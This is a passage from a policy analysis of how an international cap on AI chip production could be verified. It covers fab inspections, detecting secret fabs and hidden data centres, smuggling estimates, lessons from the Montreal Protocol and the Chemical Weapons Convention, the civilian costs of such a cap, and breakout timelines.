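| Register of chip owners and locations | High feasibility, under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
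| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to implement, effectiveness unclear | Baker and colleagues |
| Secure chip identities | High feasibility, 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Tracking of raw materials and components | Medium feasibility, 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Matching a scanned chip to its design | Open research problem | Baker and colleagues |

These are expert judgements from 2024 and 2025, and they assume that governments want the system to work. No one has tested it in a fab that was trying to cheat. Even so, a production count relies most on the methods that need the least development. Rules on how chips are used are harder to check. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify limits on data-centre computations today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

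An inspectorate could therefore start with inspectors, cameras, and counts of dies, memory and packages, and add secure identities as new chips came into production. It would first need agreed rules on how much scrap to test, how long to keep broken wafers and how large a discrepancy should lead to an investigation. Wasil and colleagues say that the expertise for fab inspections exists but there are no standards for them. They also warn that inspectors without highly specialised knowledge could miss violations. Most people with that knowledge work for chipmakers or their suppliers, so the inspectorate would have to recruit from the industry it was checking.

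## Finding undeclared factories and unrecorded chips

Even a perfect count at declared plants would miss an undeclared factory, as well as any chips made before the limit began that their owners left off the opening declarations. The factory would be easier to find, because a fab is large, stays in one place, and needs parts and supplies from a few companies for as long as it runs. Existing chips fit into ordinary buildings and need only electricity and cooling.

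### What would give a secret fab away

TSMC began building a fab in Arizona in 2021 and did not start volume production until the end of 2024, although it had no need for secrecy. Satellite images would show a building site of that size long before the fab produced its first wafer, but a fab for AI chips looks much like a fab for car chips from above.

A large fab can draw 100 megawatts and use tens of thousands of cubic metres of water a day. Its substations and water-treatment plants are visible from above, and utilities keep records of what they supply. Heavy use narrows the search but is not enough to identify a fab, because steelworks, chemical plants and data centres can need as much.

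The machines are more distinctive. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and arrives in dozens of containers, and ASML has a record of where it installed each one. The older DUV machines are more numerous, but they need regular servicing. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a study for the American Enterprise Institute, recommends that governments restrict the servicing of machines already in China. A treaty could use this dependence on servicing for verification by allowing ASML's engineers to service a machine only at a declared address. Each visit would confirm where the machine was, and inspectors could ask about any machine whose owner stopped requesting service.

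A secret fab would also need regular deliveries of chemicals. Japanese companies make most of the advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating in which the machines print a circuit. It deteriorates in storage, so the fab could not rely on a stockpile for years. The fab would need hundreds of experienced engineers, who could come from only a few employers, and colleagues there might notice them leaving. Payments are another lead, since much of a new fab's cost goes to a handful of equipment makers.

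### Whether a fab for AI chips could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody can build a secret fab for leading AI chips today because the plant would have to be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. They make the claim in passing and do not test it against any particular country.

A secret fab would be hard to hide more because of its complexity than its size. If a 7-nanometre fab gets 30 working dies from each wafer, and each die does 40% as much arithmetic as an H100, the fab would need about 8,300 wafers a year to make 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 700 a month, less than 2% of SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025. But even a fab this small needs nearly the full range of chipmaking machines, and someone has to supply the memory and package the chips.

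The claim is convincing for a country with no advanced fabs but weaker for China, which already has several hundred DUV machines. Fedasiuk and Torres say these can almost certainly print millions of high-end dies in 2026, so a secret fab of this size would need only a small share of the machines. ASML's delivery records would not cover any machines that China made itself.

Memory is a stronger check for now. If the hidden fab's dies went into packages like Huawei's 910C, which has two dies and eight HBM stacks, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need a million stacks. That is half of what Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in 2026, and CXMT's other customers would notice the shortage. The check will weaken as Chinese HBM output grows. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028.

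Better algorithms could also weaken the claim, because they might let a state do something dangerous with fewer or older chips, which a simpler fab could make. Koopmanschap and Barten accept this but reply that such a fab would still be easier to find than the data centres using its chips, so the search for hidden chips would fail first. They also recommend tracking chipmaking machines alongside the chips.

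A cheating government might use an existing building. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges at its Yongbyon nuclear site. It had installed them in an existing building within about a year and a half of expelling the international inspectors. A fab that already makes ordinary chips would offer similar cover, because its power use, deliveries and staff would look normal. Baker notes that the IAEA's Additional Protocols require states to declare certain non-nuclear facilities, such as those next to nuclear plants, and open them to inspection. A chip treaty would probably need to give inspectors the same right to visit fabs whose operators say they make no AI chips.

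### How many existing chips nobody can trace

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the world's AI chips to work out how many existing chips had no identified owner.

| Owner | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI names | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese customers, counted together | 1.12 | 6% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | |

The figures given as numbers of chips are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world's total, and Chinese companies just over 5%. A world total of 20 million fits these estimates only if it is measured in H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is different. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the roughly 800,000 Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 counted as 2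 million H100-equivalents.

The total is also a year old. If the stock reaches 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and 22% of it still has no named owner, that share will be about 12 million H100-equivalents.

Most of these are probably not hidden. Epoch AI says the "other" owners include smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that run their own models, and scientific laboratories. One of the cloud companies, CoreWeave, is running 850 megawatts of data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

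That limit is less certain than it looks, because nobody tracked individual chips. In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI divides total sales among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. A resold chip could still be listed under its first owner. The total is also an estimate, and most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales figures span a factor of about two. The sales figures cover five large designers and omit smaller ones such as Cambricon. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had added about a million H100-equivalents to the "other" category. That error was as large as the entire remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten expect.

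Smuggled chips are the best-documented part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations alleged nearly 300,000. To estimate the total from these allegations, Epoch AI guessed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light. It combined the result with a separate estimate based on the number of sellers in China and how much each one sold. ChinaTalk's own count was 452,000, also with a wide range.

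These chips would be about 3% of the world's stock but more than a third of China's, so they matter much more for a national baseline than for a world total. Accounting can reveal a discrepancy in the number of such chips even when it can't locate them. Bloomberg reported that a Singapore cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference of roughly 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, but an inspector would know which company to ask about it.

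Customs records provide another check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI also used customs data to estimate that about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there. Its ownership figures put China's share at about 9% once the smuggled chips are included. The similarity of the two estimates is encouraging, although they cover different periods and the first is based on where chips went rather than who bought them.

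### Finding the buildings

Knowing who bought a chip does not show where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located data centres holding only 15% of the world total, though it looked only for large, visible sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* collected public data on more than 500 systems and covered an estimated 10–20% of capacity.

Cooling equipment is the most useful sign of a data centre in satellite images, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how this sign weakens as a data centre gets smaller.

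| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, rare on a building this size | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units, also common on hospitals and hotels | With difficulty |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Units like those on millions of commercial buildings | No |

Electricity records have the same weakness. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Many other businesses use as much power as the smaller ones.

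Detection therefore gets much worse below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this number rests on a single analysis, which used a program by Joshua Clymer to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are not much evidence, and intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and other sources. The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult to conceal.

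The figure depends more on power than on the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) used satellite images, company statements and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and supplies them with 170 megawatts. At that rate, 10 megawatts would run fewer than 5,000. Huawei's less efficient chips are therefore easier to find than the most efficient new ones. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, a 10-megawatt site built three years from now could hold 27,000 H100-equivalents.

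The importance of a hidden site with 10,000 chips depends on what the agreement restricts. The site would hold 0.02% of a stock of 53 million, so the parties could ignore it if they limited only production. But those chips could complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the maximum in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in little more than a day, and could repeat the largest known run in about 19 months. If the agreement also limited training, the parties would therefore have to look for sites that satellites may well miss.

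Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should track chips and their supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Developers may spread a training run across many small sites, but every chip has to come from one of a few factories.

### Why the starting date matters

A reliable production record limits the search for hidden chips to those made before the record began. Once inspectors register every new chip, the hidden stock can't grow, and it shrinks as chips fail because its owner can't easily replace them. Investigators can then concentrate on older models, for which the designers and server makers still have sales records.

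Every year without a record adds to what those investigators must reconstruct. Suppose they can eventually account for 95% of everything made before the record begins, and output keeps growing 2.5 times a year. In millions of H100-equivalents:

| Record begins at the end of | Total made by then | Never accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 1 |
| 2026 | 53 | 2.7 |
| 2027 | 136 | 6.8 |
| 2028 | 342 | 17 |

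Starting three years later leaves a gap nearly as large as the world's stock at the end of 2025. The 95% figure is also generous for a late start, because older sales get harder to trace as owners resell chips, go bankrupt and throw away paperwork.

How much an uncounted 5% matters also depends on what happens to the other chips. If everyone keeps them running, a country that hides 5% of its stock gains little. If a wider agreement shut down 90% of all chips, the same 5% would give that country about 50% more computing power than it was allowed.

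Time helps inspectors in some ways once the record begins, but better algorithms would make the remaining hidden chips more useful every year. Inspectors should therefore do most of their searching for old chips at the start of an agreement.

Earlier disarmament shows the value of good records. South Africa dismantled six nuclear weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It later gave the IAEA the operating records of its enrichment plant, and inspectors used them to check how much weapons-grade uranium it had made. Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons in 1991 with no inspectors present and few records, and for more than a decade it could not prove that they were gone. A company that scraps old accelerators today without recording their serial numbers could leave its government with the same problem on a smaller scale. Governments could require companies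 to keep sales and disposal records now, before there is a treaty.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

Whistleblowers and interviews can reveal activity that satellites can't see. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblowers remain useful when chips are spread over many small sites, which makes physical searches difficult. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, including for checking claims about chip production.

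The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know about the site. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 86% for a secret fab known to 2,000 people and 5% for a hidden data centre known to 50. Both figures would be lower in a country that punishes informants and their families, so a programme would need to offer asylum and money as well as a safe way to make contact. Inspectors would also receive false reports, some from people who wanted the money.

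Interviews let inspectors question people who would not come forward on their own. Their value depends on whether witnesses can speak freely, and in Iraq officials often sat in on them. Iraq's largest disclosure came after Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in 1995. Iraq then gave inspectors a huge collection of documents it had hidden from them for four years.

Wasil and colleagues say that no detection method is foolproof and recommend combining several, so that one can catch what another misses. MIRI, the institute behind the draft by Scher and colleagues, responds in much the same way to the concern that countries would cheat in secret. If satellites had a 50% chance of exposing a hidden site, supplier records a 40% chance and informants a 30% chance, and the methods failed independently, all three would miss it 21% of the time. But a government hiding a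 site would presumably try to defeat all three, so the real chance of missing it would be higher.

### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection lets one party demand a visit to an undeclared site that it suspects. This is the most direct way to settle a suspicion, but it requires knowing where to look. It suits fabs better than data centres, because chips are much easier to move than the contents of a fab. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them into the suspected site, and nobody could clear out a fab in that time.

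Governments would worry about what inspectors might see. The most plausible place for a secret cluster is a military or intelligence site, where a state has good reasons to refuse entry even if there is no cluster there. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that research on new verification technology has focused on increasing transparency and neglected the added security risks. Host governments could cover equipment and limit which rooms inspectors enter, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, but each restriction would leave something unchecked.

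A single discovery can prove that a country has hidden chips, but clean inspections can't prove that it has none, which Harack and colleagues call an asymmetric burden of proof. A suspicious government would therefore be tempted to request challenge inspections often, which would be tiresome for an honest government, so a treaty would probably limit each party to a few requests a year. In practice, states may be reluctant to make them. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, perhaps because a wrong accusation is embarrassing and a correct one may reveal an intelligence source.

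A suspected state can also refuse an inspection. In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency had a strong case because its samples contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had made. Chip inspectors could make a comparable case only if they had a production history to check a country's declarations against.

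## Civilian demand for the same chips

Most AI chips are used for ordinary commercial work, so a production limit would mainly affect buyers who aren't building anything dangerous. The leading AI laboratories used well under half of the chips running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that even at Google, the company's own laboratory used slightly under half of its chips, and the rest served cloud customers and Google's other products.

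### Where civilian and dangerous uses overlap

The same kind of accelerator can be used to predict the shape of a protein, rank web pages or simulate a warhead. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California simulates American nuclear weapons on El Capitan, a supercomputer with more than 40,000 AMD accelerators. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee uses closely related AMD chips for civilian science.

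A single program can serve both medical and military purposes. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported changing a drug-discovery model to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. This took too little computing power for any production limit to have prevented it. But because the same chip could run either version of the model, an inspector at a packaging plant could not certify the chip as medical.

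Phone and AI chips share factories, so a treaty's effect on phone makers depends on what it limits. A cap on all advanced wafers would make phone makers bid against AI companies for a fixed supply, while a cap on accelerators alone would leave foundries with spare capacity to offer phone makers. The same is true of memory. Micron says that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary computer memory. The 288 gigabytes on one Nvidia B300 therefore use capacity that could supply 54 laptops with 16 gigabytes each, so laptop buyers might gain from a limit on accelerators.

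Gaming cards can do some of an accelerator's work, and phones and laptops can do a little. A strict limit on accelerators would make these substitutes more attractive.

### What a limit would cost

Chips were already scarce enough in 2026 to push up rental prices without any treaty. How far a limit would push prices up depends on how readily buyers give up chips when they get dearer. Economists call this the elasticity of demand. If it is constant and equal to e, then:

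price with the limit ÷ price without it = (output without the limit ÷ output with it)^(1/e)

Suppose factories would have made 2.5 times as much computing power in 2027 as in 2026, but a treaty holds them to the 2026 level.

| Elasticity (e) | How buyers behave | Price compared with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Many drop out as prices rise | 1.6 times |
| 1 | Total spending stays the same | 2.5 times |
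| 0.5 | Most keep buying at almost any price | 6.3 times |

Small users with marginal projects would probably behave as in the first row. The leading AI companies might be closer to the last row, since each would expect its rivals to buy any chips it didn't.

A much lower figure comes from Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he guesses that the plan's chip rules would raise prices by a few percent. He adds that the price of computing power falls by 30% a year anyway, which would cancel a 5% rise in about seven weeks.

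That guess is reasonable for registration and inspections, but not for a binding ceiling. If a treaty fixes the total computing power that factories may add each year, cheaper manufacturing does not increase the supply. The price then depends on how much buyers will pay, and it could keep rising while production costs fall.

### Who would pay

Chipmakers might not lose money under a production limit. Suppose that without a limit they would sell 10 million accelerators at $20,000 each, and that each costs $6,000 to make. They would take in $200 billion and keep $140 billion after manufacturing costs. If a limit halves output and the price doubles, customers still pay $200 billion, but for half as many chips, and chipmakers keep $170 billion because they spend less on manufacturing.

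Equipment makers would do much worse, because fabs with a fixed output replace worn machines but have little reason to add new ones. Investors who financed data centres expecting plentiful chips would also lose, as would the builders and power companies serving those centres.

Governments could hold prices down, but someone would then have to decide who got the chips. Large cloud companies would probably get them first because they have long-term contracts with suppliers. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that the cost of computing has already marginalised academics and smaller companies, and they propose a market in AI permits to reward efficiency. A production limit would also reward efficiency by making chips expensive, but the higher price would affect universities long before it affected Google.

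Quotas based on present output would be most unfair to countries that have no fabs today. Those countries would get no quota and would have to buy chips from members that had one, competing with much richer customers.

### How the Montreal Protocol divided a useful product

Governments have capped production of a valuable civilian product before. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, make foam and clean circuit boards, but they damaged the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to freeze output of five CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments ended nearly all production, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

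The protocol limits two quantities for each country. In their present form they are:

- production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount used up in making other chemicals
- consumption = production + imports − exports

Each chemical counts in proportion to the damage it does to ozone, with CFC-11 set at 1. A tonne of CFC-115 counts as 0.6 tonnes of CFC-11, much as a slow AI chip would count as a fraction of an H100.

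Applied to AI chips, in millions of H100-equivalents, the second formula might give:

| Country | Made | Imported | Exported | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

If a treaty froze only production, A could keep all 8 million of its chips and leave D with none. If it also froze consumption, A could keep only 5 million and would have to export the other 3 million or not make them. A limit on consumption in the producing countries therefore protects importing countries. The protocol also let producers exceed their own limits by 10 to 15% of their 1986 output to supply developing countries.

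The formula would be harder to apply to chips. The protocol counts CFCs shipped in bulk but not those inside exported refrigerators. Accelerators often cross borders inside servers, so customs officers would have to count the chips in each server. A's companies could also rent D's data centres. The chips would then count as D's consumption even though A's companies were using them, and only a check on who used them would reveal this.

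Negotiators of the 1987 Montreal Protocol chose 1986 as the base year, but the Soviet Union had new plants in its five-year plan and won a clause that let countries add the output of some factories already under construction to their baselines. Any government with a half-built fab would presumably ask for the same in a chip agreement.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person annually. China and India still stayed out. They used few CFCs at the time but expected to build many refrigerators. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries agreed to set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Donors have since put more than $4 billion into it.

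According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the plan would also offer latecomers data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth these create, in exchange for following the rules. Alexander calls this a nice gesture rather than a necessity, because none of these countries can do much with AI by itself. Most of them probably do have less leverage than China and India had, since those two could make their own CFCs. But countries such as Malaysia already host data centres and chip-packaging plants, and inspectors would need their cooperation.

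The protocol's success depended heavily on substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could sell replacement chemicals, and most users eventually got the same refrigeration by other means. AI chips have no comparable substitute, because a different chip that does the same work would have to count towards the limit too. Buyers would have less computing power, which would give them a reason to oppose the treaty for as long as it lasted.

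### Exemptions and permits

The protocol allowed exemptions for essential uses, which had to be necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and have no feasible alternative. Members approved a quantity for each country, and these exemptions kept CFC inhalers for asthma on the market for years after 1996. The exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, were much looser. Rich countries were due to stop using it by 2005, but that year the United States received exemptions for more than a third of its 1991 baseline, largely for farmers who said they had no good alternative.

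Chip exemptions would face the same lobbying and would also be easier to abuse. A hospital's accelerators can read scans during the day and train a language model at night, whereas hardly anyone would take the CFC out of an inhaler to use it in an air conditioner. An exemption for medical chips would therefore require checks on what the chips did for as long as they worked. A hospital could instead rent time from a large data centre, but inspectors would then have to check what that data centre was running.

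Permits make these checks unnecessary, because a factory needs a permit whatever the chip is for. The American government used tradable permits to limit CFCs, and gave them free to producers and importers based on their 1986 market shares. Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, at $1.37 a pound for the most common types, partly to capture the profits that scarcity was likely to bring producers.

An auction would capture those profits. In the example with 5 million chips at $40,000, a permit price of $20,000 would raise $100 billion and leave makers the same margin per chip as before. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, report that Plan A would use such a market for computing power and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. The dividend would compensate people in the countries that sold permits, but buyers elsewhere would pay the higher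 price and receive nothing unless governments agreed to share the money.

Plan A also puts every new and existing AI chip in data centres that both the United States and China can audit. Hospitals and search companies could keep using the chips there, so civilian customers would lose less than under a tight production cap. But auditors would need to see what the data centres were running, which isn't necessary when counting chips at factories.

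| Remedy | What inspectors must check besides factory output |
|---|---|
| Exemptions for approved uses | What each exempt chip does throughout its life |
| Permits sold or traded | Only who holds the permits |
| Unlimited chips with restricted functions | Whether owners can remove the restriction |
| Chips only in monitored data centres | Where every chip is and what it runs |
| Compensation | Nothing about chips, only the payments |

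Permits and compensation fit within a production limit, while exemptions and monitored data centres go well beyond one. Restricted chips fall in between, because inspectors can test a permanent restriction at the factory, but if owners can undo it, someone has to check the chips after they are sold.

### Inspecting civilian plants without a cap

The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates dual-use chemicals mostly without limiting output. It bans toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes such as industry, medicine and research, and only in types and quantities that suit those purposes. For most chemicals, a company may make as much as it can sell. The convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules.

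| Schedule | Example and civilian use | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin; almost none | At most 1 tonne per country, for permitted purposes |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, a mustard gas ingredient; inks and dyes | Declare plants above 1 tonne a year, inspect above 10 |
| 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas; plastics | Declare plants above 30 tonnes a year, inspect above 200 |

The Schedule 2 figures apply to most of its chemicals, though a few have lower thresholds. The convention's inspectorate visits about 240 industrial sites in a normal year. Inspectors compare a plant's records and equipment with its declaration and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. Visits to Schedule 3 plants last no more than a day unless both sides agree to extend them. The chemical industry helped design the system, and several governments tested it at working plants before signing the convention.

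A chip treaty could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's graded lists. It might cap production of data-centre accelerators, require makers of high-end gaming cards to declare their output, and leave phone processors unregulated. The convention's light inspections would be harder to copy. Phosgene that has been made into plastic can no longer be used as a weapon, and a civilian plant usually needs new equipment to make sarin, but an accelerator can switch from ordinary work to a forbidden training run in minutes. Annual inspections would reveal little about how it had been used in between, so a treaty that allowed chips only for permitted purposes would need nearly continuous monitoring. A production limit avoids this problem but reduces harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

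Some toxic chemicals are too widely used to be listed in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chlorine, which treats drinking water, is not listed, and the Syrian government used it as a weapon after joining the convention in 2013. That still violated the convention, which bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Similarly, nobody could inspect every consumer computer, but a treaty could still forbid anyone from combining them for a banned training run.

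### Consumer hardware

Gaming cards are the most serious substitute for data-centre chips. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* found that a high-end gaming card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-centre chip. It estimated that the data-centre chip would be about three times as fast at training large models in 2025. For the price of one data-centre chip, a buyer could therefore get at least ten gaming cards, which together would do more than three times as much training, before counting the extra servers, power and networking. If a limit doubled the price of data-centre chips, that ratio would double too.

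The software and shape of gaming cards do not suit data centres, and Nvidia's licence forbids many data-centre uses, but IAPS thinks a substantial engineering effort could overcome these problems. According to news reports, Chinese workshops already refit gaming cards with more memory for AI work. IAPS estimated that a well-funded Chinese effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards within ten years. That would be enough to develop significant AI capabilities, though not to keep up with the leading developers.

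IAPS was studying export controls on one country, whereas a worldwide limit on accelerators would give every AI company a reason to buy gaming cards. A treaty that exempted those cards could therefore fail quickly. The United States lets exporters of cards above its TPP threshold use a licence exception if the chips were not designed or marketed for data centres. If a treaty instead counted the best gaming cards, gamers would have to bid against AI companies for them.

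Phones and laptops are much less useful for training, because they have little memory and slow connections to one another. Plan A estimates, as Astral Codex Ten reports, that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, or 400 to 800 million devices if there are 8 billion in total. Alexander considers it barely possible that the Chinese government could enlist that many, and he rules out its doing so in secret. Even with AI chips, the largest successful training run spread over distant sites has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

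The estimate would fall as algorithms improved. If methods became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same model would need only 0.2 to 0.4% of today's devices, which is still 15 to 30 million. A criminal could conceivably infect that many with malware, but the owners would probably notice hot phones and flat batteries.

Plan A would not restrict consumer hardware for now. If production seemed on course to reach about twice the present level, governments could require tradable permits for consumer chips, have makers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI, or combine the two by requiring permits only for chips without the redesign. At current growth rates, production would double by the mid-2030s, though rapid economic growth driven by AI could make this happen sooner. Astral Codex Ten expects that makers would rather redesign the chips than pay for permits.

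Some readers of Astral Codex Ten doubted that such a redesign is possible. Graphics and AI both consist largely of multiplying and adding numbers, so one reader asked how a chip could run graphics but not AI. Another, who builds home servers from old data-centre parts, did not want a computer that restricts its owner. Others replied that specialised chips have a large advantage for AI, and that regulators often draw somewhat arbitrary lines.

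How easily a civilian chip could be converted for large AI training runs depends on how it is restricted. A software limit can fail, as Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining did. A designer could instead leave out the fast memory and data links that large training runs need, which no software update could add. The refitted gaming cards suggest that a skilled workshop might still add some of the missing hardware, but doing this to millions of phones would be much harder.

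### The surveillance objection

Several critics of Plan A called it an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi (2026) lists fear of authoritarian control among the ten main objections to the plan. He replies that large problems often have real downsides, that restrictions on computing are not in themselves authoritarian, and that critics should suggest better ways to carry them out.

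Alexander answers in more detail in Astral Codex Ten. Under Plan A, chip factories, data centres and large buyers such as Google would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. He compares this with American rules on controlled drugs such as Xanax, whose makers and pharmacies must also register and keep the product secure. Most people never notice those rules, and a month's supply of Xanax costs $14. He guesses that if regulated industries were ranked by how annoying their rules are, Plan A would move chipmaking from the middle to about the 95th percentile. He also points out that US export rules from January 2026 already make chipmakers check their customers, and that the plan's critics have protested little about them.

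The reply is convincing for a production limit alone, because inspectors would visit a few dozen factories and nobody would need to know who bought a chip or why. The reply is weaker for the rest of Plan A, which would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in any data centre. An American hospital that relied on those chips would depend on China choosing not to halt them, and the drug rules contain nothing similar. The plan would also ban the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alexander accepts that this is a real loss of freedom, though he says it requires no searches of people's computers.

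The drug rules also cover sales to patients, which pharmacies record in a database that doctors across the state can consult. Chip rules that checked use would similarly extend to individual customers. Alexander himself complains about the paperwork and occasional crippling shortages.

One of those shortages involved a production limit. The Drug Enforcement Administration sets a yearly ceiling on the amphetamine in Adderall and divides it among manufacturers. Patients struggled to fill prescriptions from late 2022. The agency and the Food and Drug Administration later said that manufacturers had sold only about 70% of what their quotas for that year allowed. Some makers had production problems, and their unused shares did not automatically pass to others. A chip treaty could reduce this risk by letting a factory with a fault or a power cut transfer its unused permits to another within the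 same year.

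## Violations, withdrawal and spare capacity

A limit on output does not restrict a country's capacity to make chips. A government could keep to its quota while owning twice the fabs it needed, then leave the agreement and run them all. The optional cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent this. It would remove the commercial reason to build more fabs, but a government that planned to leave could build them anyway.

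Little capacity is idle today. Tom's Hardware (2025) reports that TSMC's chief executive described its advanced capacity as about three times short of demand. A treaty that halved output would leave half of the existing plants' AI capacity idle from the first day.

### How long a breakout would take

Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement and building up forbidden capacity before others can respond. For chips, a simple estimate is:

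time to make N new chips = manufacturing cycle time + N ÷ monthly capacity

Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* puts the cycle time from blank wafer to finished accelerator, including fabrication and packaging, at around four to six months. Epoch AI places die fabrication about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, which roughly fits the lower end of that range.

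Suppose two countries are each allowed to make 500,000 H100-equivalents a month, and the production cycle takes five months. One country has 10% more capacity than it needs to fill its quota, and the other has twice as much as it needs.

| | 10% spare capacity | Twice the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly capacity | 550,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Time to 3 million new chips | 10.5 months | 8 months |
| Time to 3 million more than the quota allowed | 65 months | 11 months |

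The two countries would reach 3 million new chips within three months of each other, because both could have made most of those chips legally. Spare capacity has a much larger effect on the number of chips made beyond the legal limit. The first country gains only 50,000 chips a month by cheating, while the second gains 500,000.

For a large producer, the cycle time accounts for most of the wait. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites IFP's estimates that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300s in 2026, and Huawei 62,000 to 160,000. At those rates, after the initial five-month wait, American companies would need about five days of output to make 100,000, and Huawei would need between 7 and 20 months. But most of the "American" chips come from Taiwan, so an American breakout would depend on Taiwan's cooperation.

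A country could shorten the wait by stockpiling unpackaged dies and memory, since packaging takes only about two months. Inspectors could not treat every such stock as a sign of cheating, because chip companies also hold unfinished products in the normal course of business. Nvidia reported $8.8 billion of them in its accounts for January 2026, which Epoch AI used to estimate production. A government could also order its foundries to rush production. Foundries already sell faster processing at a large premium, according to Culpium, but a rushed wafer finishes sooner largely because it moves ahead of others in the queue, so a fab cannot rush every wafer.

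### Limiting capacity as well as output

A treaty could limit the number of fabs and lithography machines each country owns. Like a cap on wafers, this would be a loose limit, because a government could order a fab to switch from phone chips to AI chips even if no machines were idle. Limits on packaging lines and HBM production would be tighter.

Inspectors would need to check packaging plants often, because these plants can expand quickly. Epoch AI cites industry estimates that TSMC's capacity for its main AI packaging method grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later.

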